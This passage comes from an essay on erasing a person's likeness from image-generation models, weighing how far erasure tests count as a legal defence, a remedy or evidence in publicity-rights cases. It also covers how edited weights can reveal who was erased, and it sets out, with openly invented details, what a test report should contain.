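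Suno's tags resemble the erasure methods that replace a name with something more general. They raise the same difficulty as the Anonymization Prompt, whose descriptions can keep a person's glasses and clothes. If a system replaced "Perrin Aldecott" with "quiz host, mustard suit, brass bell", it would remove his name but keep much of what identifies him. A ruling on Suno's filter could help show how courts regard such substitutions, although the judge may treat a musical style differently from a visual likeness.

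Suno also argues that federal copyright law overrides the musicians' state-law claims because Congress chose not to protect style. Perkins Coie's *Reface/Off?* (2023) predicted that AI companies would keep raising this argument after NeoCortext raised it in *Young*. The argument failed in that case because Young objected to the use of his likeness to sell subscriptions, not to the distribution of the clips.

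The law is least clear for a developer who releases a model's weights for others to download. The developer may never see the pictures people make or earn anything from them. If it put a generated picture of Aldecott on the model's download page, it would be using him to promote a product, much like any other advertiser. Otherwise, a claimant would need to show that training or distributing the model itself uses his identity. The musicians' allegation about encoded identities resembles that argument, but neither *Young* ruling decided such a question. The NO FAKES bill would generally exclude general-purpose tools.

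An output test could not settle a claim that training on Aldecott's photographs used his identity unlawfully. A later edit might prevent further harm, but it would not undo the earlier use.

### Why passing gives no immunity

A leakage rate is measured over many images, but a legal claim can concern just one. If users generate 100,000 pictures from prompts like those in a test, a rate of 0.1% means about 100 pictures that identify Aldecott. If an advertiser used one of them, Aldecott could sue over it despite the low rate.

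The advertiser can also add clues that the tester never saw, such as the caption "Let it ring". A user can download the model and then train an add-on file on Aldecott's photographs. In both cases the developer could argue that the identification came from someone else's work, and the test would be useful evidence for that.

Bogen and colleagues used the example of CommonCanvas to show that removing data does not control a model's outputs. They also argue that suppressing outputs is unlikely to achieve perfect legal compliance, partly because a developer would have to anticipate what people might do with the outputs in a potentially infinite number of settings. They compare generative models to the personal computer, which people can use to commit fraud or to write a Broadway musical.

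This argument fits publicity law particularly well, because the model generates the picture before anybody decides whether to use it in a news report or an advertisement. A developer could block both uses, but no change to the weights can allow one and prevent the other.

### Erasure as a remedy or as evidence of effort

Imperfect erasure may still be useful to a court. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), an article on privacy law, argues that regulators should treat unlearning as a partial remedy, alongside measures such as collecting less data. It also argues that the remedy should be proportionate to the harm. Targeted unlearning might be enough for a limited violation, while a serious one might justify making a company give up the whole model.

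Hutson and colleagues recommend two layers of protection. "Heavier" methods, meaning exact or certified unlearning, would handle legally significant requests and leave a "defensible record" for audits, while lighter filters would handle daily use. Exact and certified unlearning come with a guarantee about the influence of particular training data. ESD, UCE and MACE offer no such guarantee, so a thorough test would have to serve as their defensible record. Hutson and colleagues also warn that unlearning can satisfy the form of a legal duty without serving its purpose.

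Reasonable effort has a clearer role in European law. The European Union's AI Act, which Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) examine in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce certain risks "as far as technically feasible" and to keep the remaining risk acceptable. A method that reduces a risk without eliminating it could help meet such a duty. Marino and colleagues count only methods that change a model's parameters as unlearning, so an output filter would need a separate assessment. They also find that current unlearning methods often fall short of what the Act would require.

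American publicity law has no general rule that a defendant need only do what is feasible. Under California's common law, an honest mistake is no defence, so careful erasure would not by itself defeat Aldecott's claim. It might help rebut an allegation of knowing use, or persuade a court not to award punitive damages, which Isbell and the other musicians are seeking.

The case for erasure is stronger as a remedy than as a defence. James and the musicians both want court orders to stop the use of their identities. If a court ordered a developer to "remove" Aldecott, the two sides could argue for years about what that meant. An order to keep the evocation rate below 1% on an agreed set of prompts would be far easier to enforce, because the developer would know what to do and Aldecott's lawyers could repeat the test after each update. He could still sue over any picture that evoked him and appeared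 in an advertisement.

### How an erasure can expose the person

Someone who asks a developer to erase them may want to keep the request private. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edited weights can reveal what the developer erased. The paper's method, TRACER, needs the original weights, the edited weights and a list of possible concepts. It doesn't require generating any pictures or knowing which erasure method the developer used.

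The simplified version of UCE described earlier shows why this is possible. If *e* is the embedding of Aldecott's name and *a* is that of "a man", the edit changes each attention matrix *W* by

$$\Delta W = W' - W = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,W(a-e)\,e^{\top}$$

Anyone who has both versions of the matrix can subtract one from the other, find the direction *e*, and look for the name that matches it.

Real edits are less tidy, so TRACER combines the changes from all the edited matrices into one footprint, *G*, built from the products Δ*W*ᵀΔ*W*. It then measures how much of the footprint a set of candidate concepts, *S*, explains:

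$$\text{coverage}(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)}$$

Here *P_S* keeps only the directions that belong to the candidates, and tr adds up the strength of the change in every direction. In the simplified case, Aldecott's name has a coverage of 1, while a name whose embedding overlaps with his by 0.5 has a coverage of 0.25. TRACER picks the candidate that explains the most change, then the one that explains the most of what is left, and so on. It also gives less weight to directions that many candidates share. When no remaining candidate stands out, it estimates how many concepts the developer erased.

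Deng and colleagues tested TRACER, whose search takes seconds, on everyday objects such as churches and pizzas. They counted a result as correct only if it listed every erased object and no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER was correct for every UCE model, even with 20 objects erased, and for every MACE model with up to 10. For ESD, it was correct every time with one or three objects and 94% of the time with five. It also identified the targets every time for AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which resist attacks on the erased concept better than most methods.

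These figures don't measure how well TRACER would work on people, whose names might be harder to tell apart. But TRACER can search for any name on its list, and lists of celebrities are easy to find. It can't show whether Aldecott asked for the erasure or the developer acted alone, but people may assume that Aldecott asked. If someone asked for erasure because strangers were making sexual images of them, that assumption could attract the people they wanted to avoid.

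A hosted service that keeps its edited weights private is not exposed to TRACER, but its pictures may still reveal who was erased. If every other presenter's name produces a portrait and Aldecott's produces random scenery, as can happen with ESD, users will guess the reason. Marino and colleagues describe a related risk, in which forgetting something too thoroughly reveals that it was in the training data. A developer could make individual erasure requests less conspicuous by erasing a large group, such as every television presenter, but that would also prevent other users from generating lawful pictures.

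### What a test report should contain

When deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, American federal judges often consider the method's error rate and whether other experts can test the method. A report that gives only a leakage rate is therefore of little use to them. The table uses invented details to show what Aldecott's report might include.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Release 2.1, with a checksum, a short code calculated from the weights file that changes if the file does |
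| Safeguards in place | Name erased from the weights; prompt and output filters switched off |
| Criterion | Evocation: an image fails if at least half of the viewers name Aldecott |
| Access | Text prompts only, with no uploaded pictures, algorithmic search or further training |
| Attempts | 200 name-free prompts, five images from each, all of them counted |
| Judges | 20 viewers per image who know *The Ninth Bell*, recruited without mention of Aldecott and unaware of which model made the image |
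| Error rates | None of 200 pictures of other quiz hosts counted as Aldecott; 49 of 50 real photographs of him did |
| Result | 3.0% (95% interval 1.6% to 5.4%); control model 1.0%; worst prompt 100% |

The error rates apply to the final decision about an image, since an occasional wrong answer from one viewer rarely changes whether half the viewers name Aldecott. Even so, a result of none in 200 is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5%. Real photographs are also easier to recognise than many generated images, so the viewers may have missed more than one in 50 of the generated images.

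The model version and the safeguards matter most when somebody disputes where a picture came from. A hosted service may have changed its model several times since the test, and a test with the filters on is weak evidence of how a downloaded copy without them behaves. The tester should therefore keep every prompt, image and random seed, so that an expert for either side can generate the pictures again and show them to a new panel.

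A claimant will usually care most about the worst prompt and any picture already published. A regulator may want to compare successive versions, which works only if the prompts, the criterion and the kind of viewers stay the same. In a lawsuit, the test should match what the defendant did. An attack on the weights reveals little about a company that offered only a prompt box. Testing through a prompt box is likewise a poor guide to the risk from weights that anyone can download.

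A public report that names Aldecott would disclose the information TRACER looks for. The developer can publish each person's results under a code, give Aldecott his own results, and ask the court to keep the list of names sealed.
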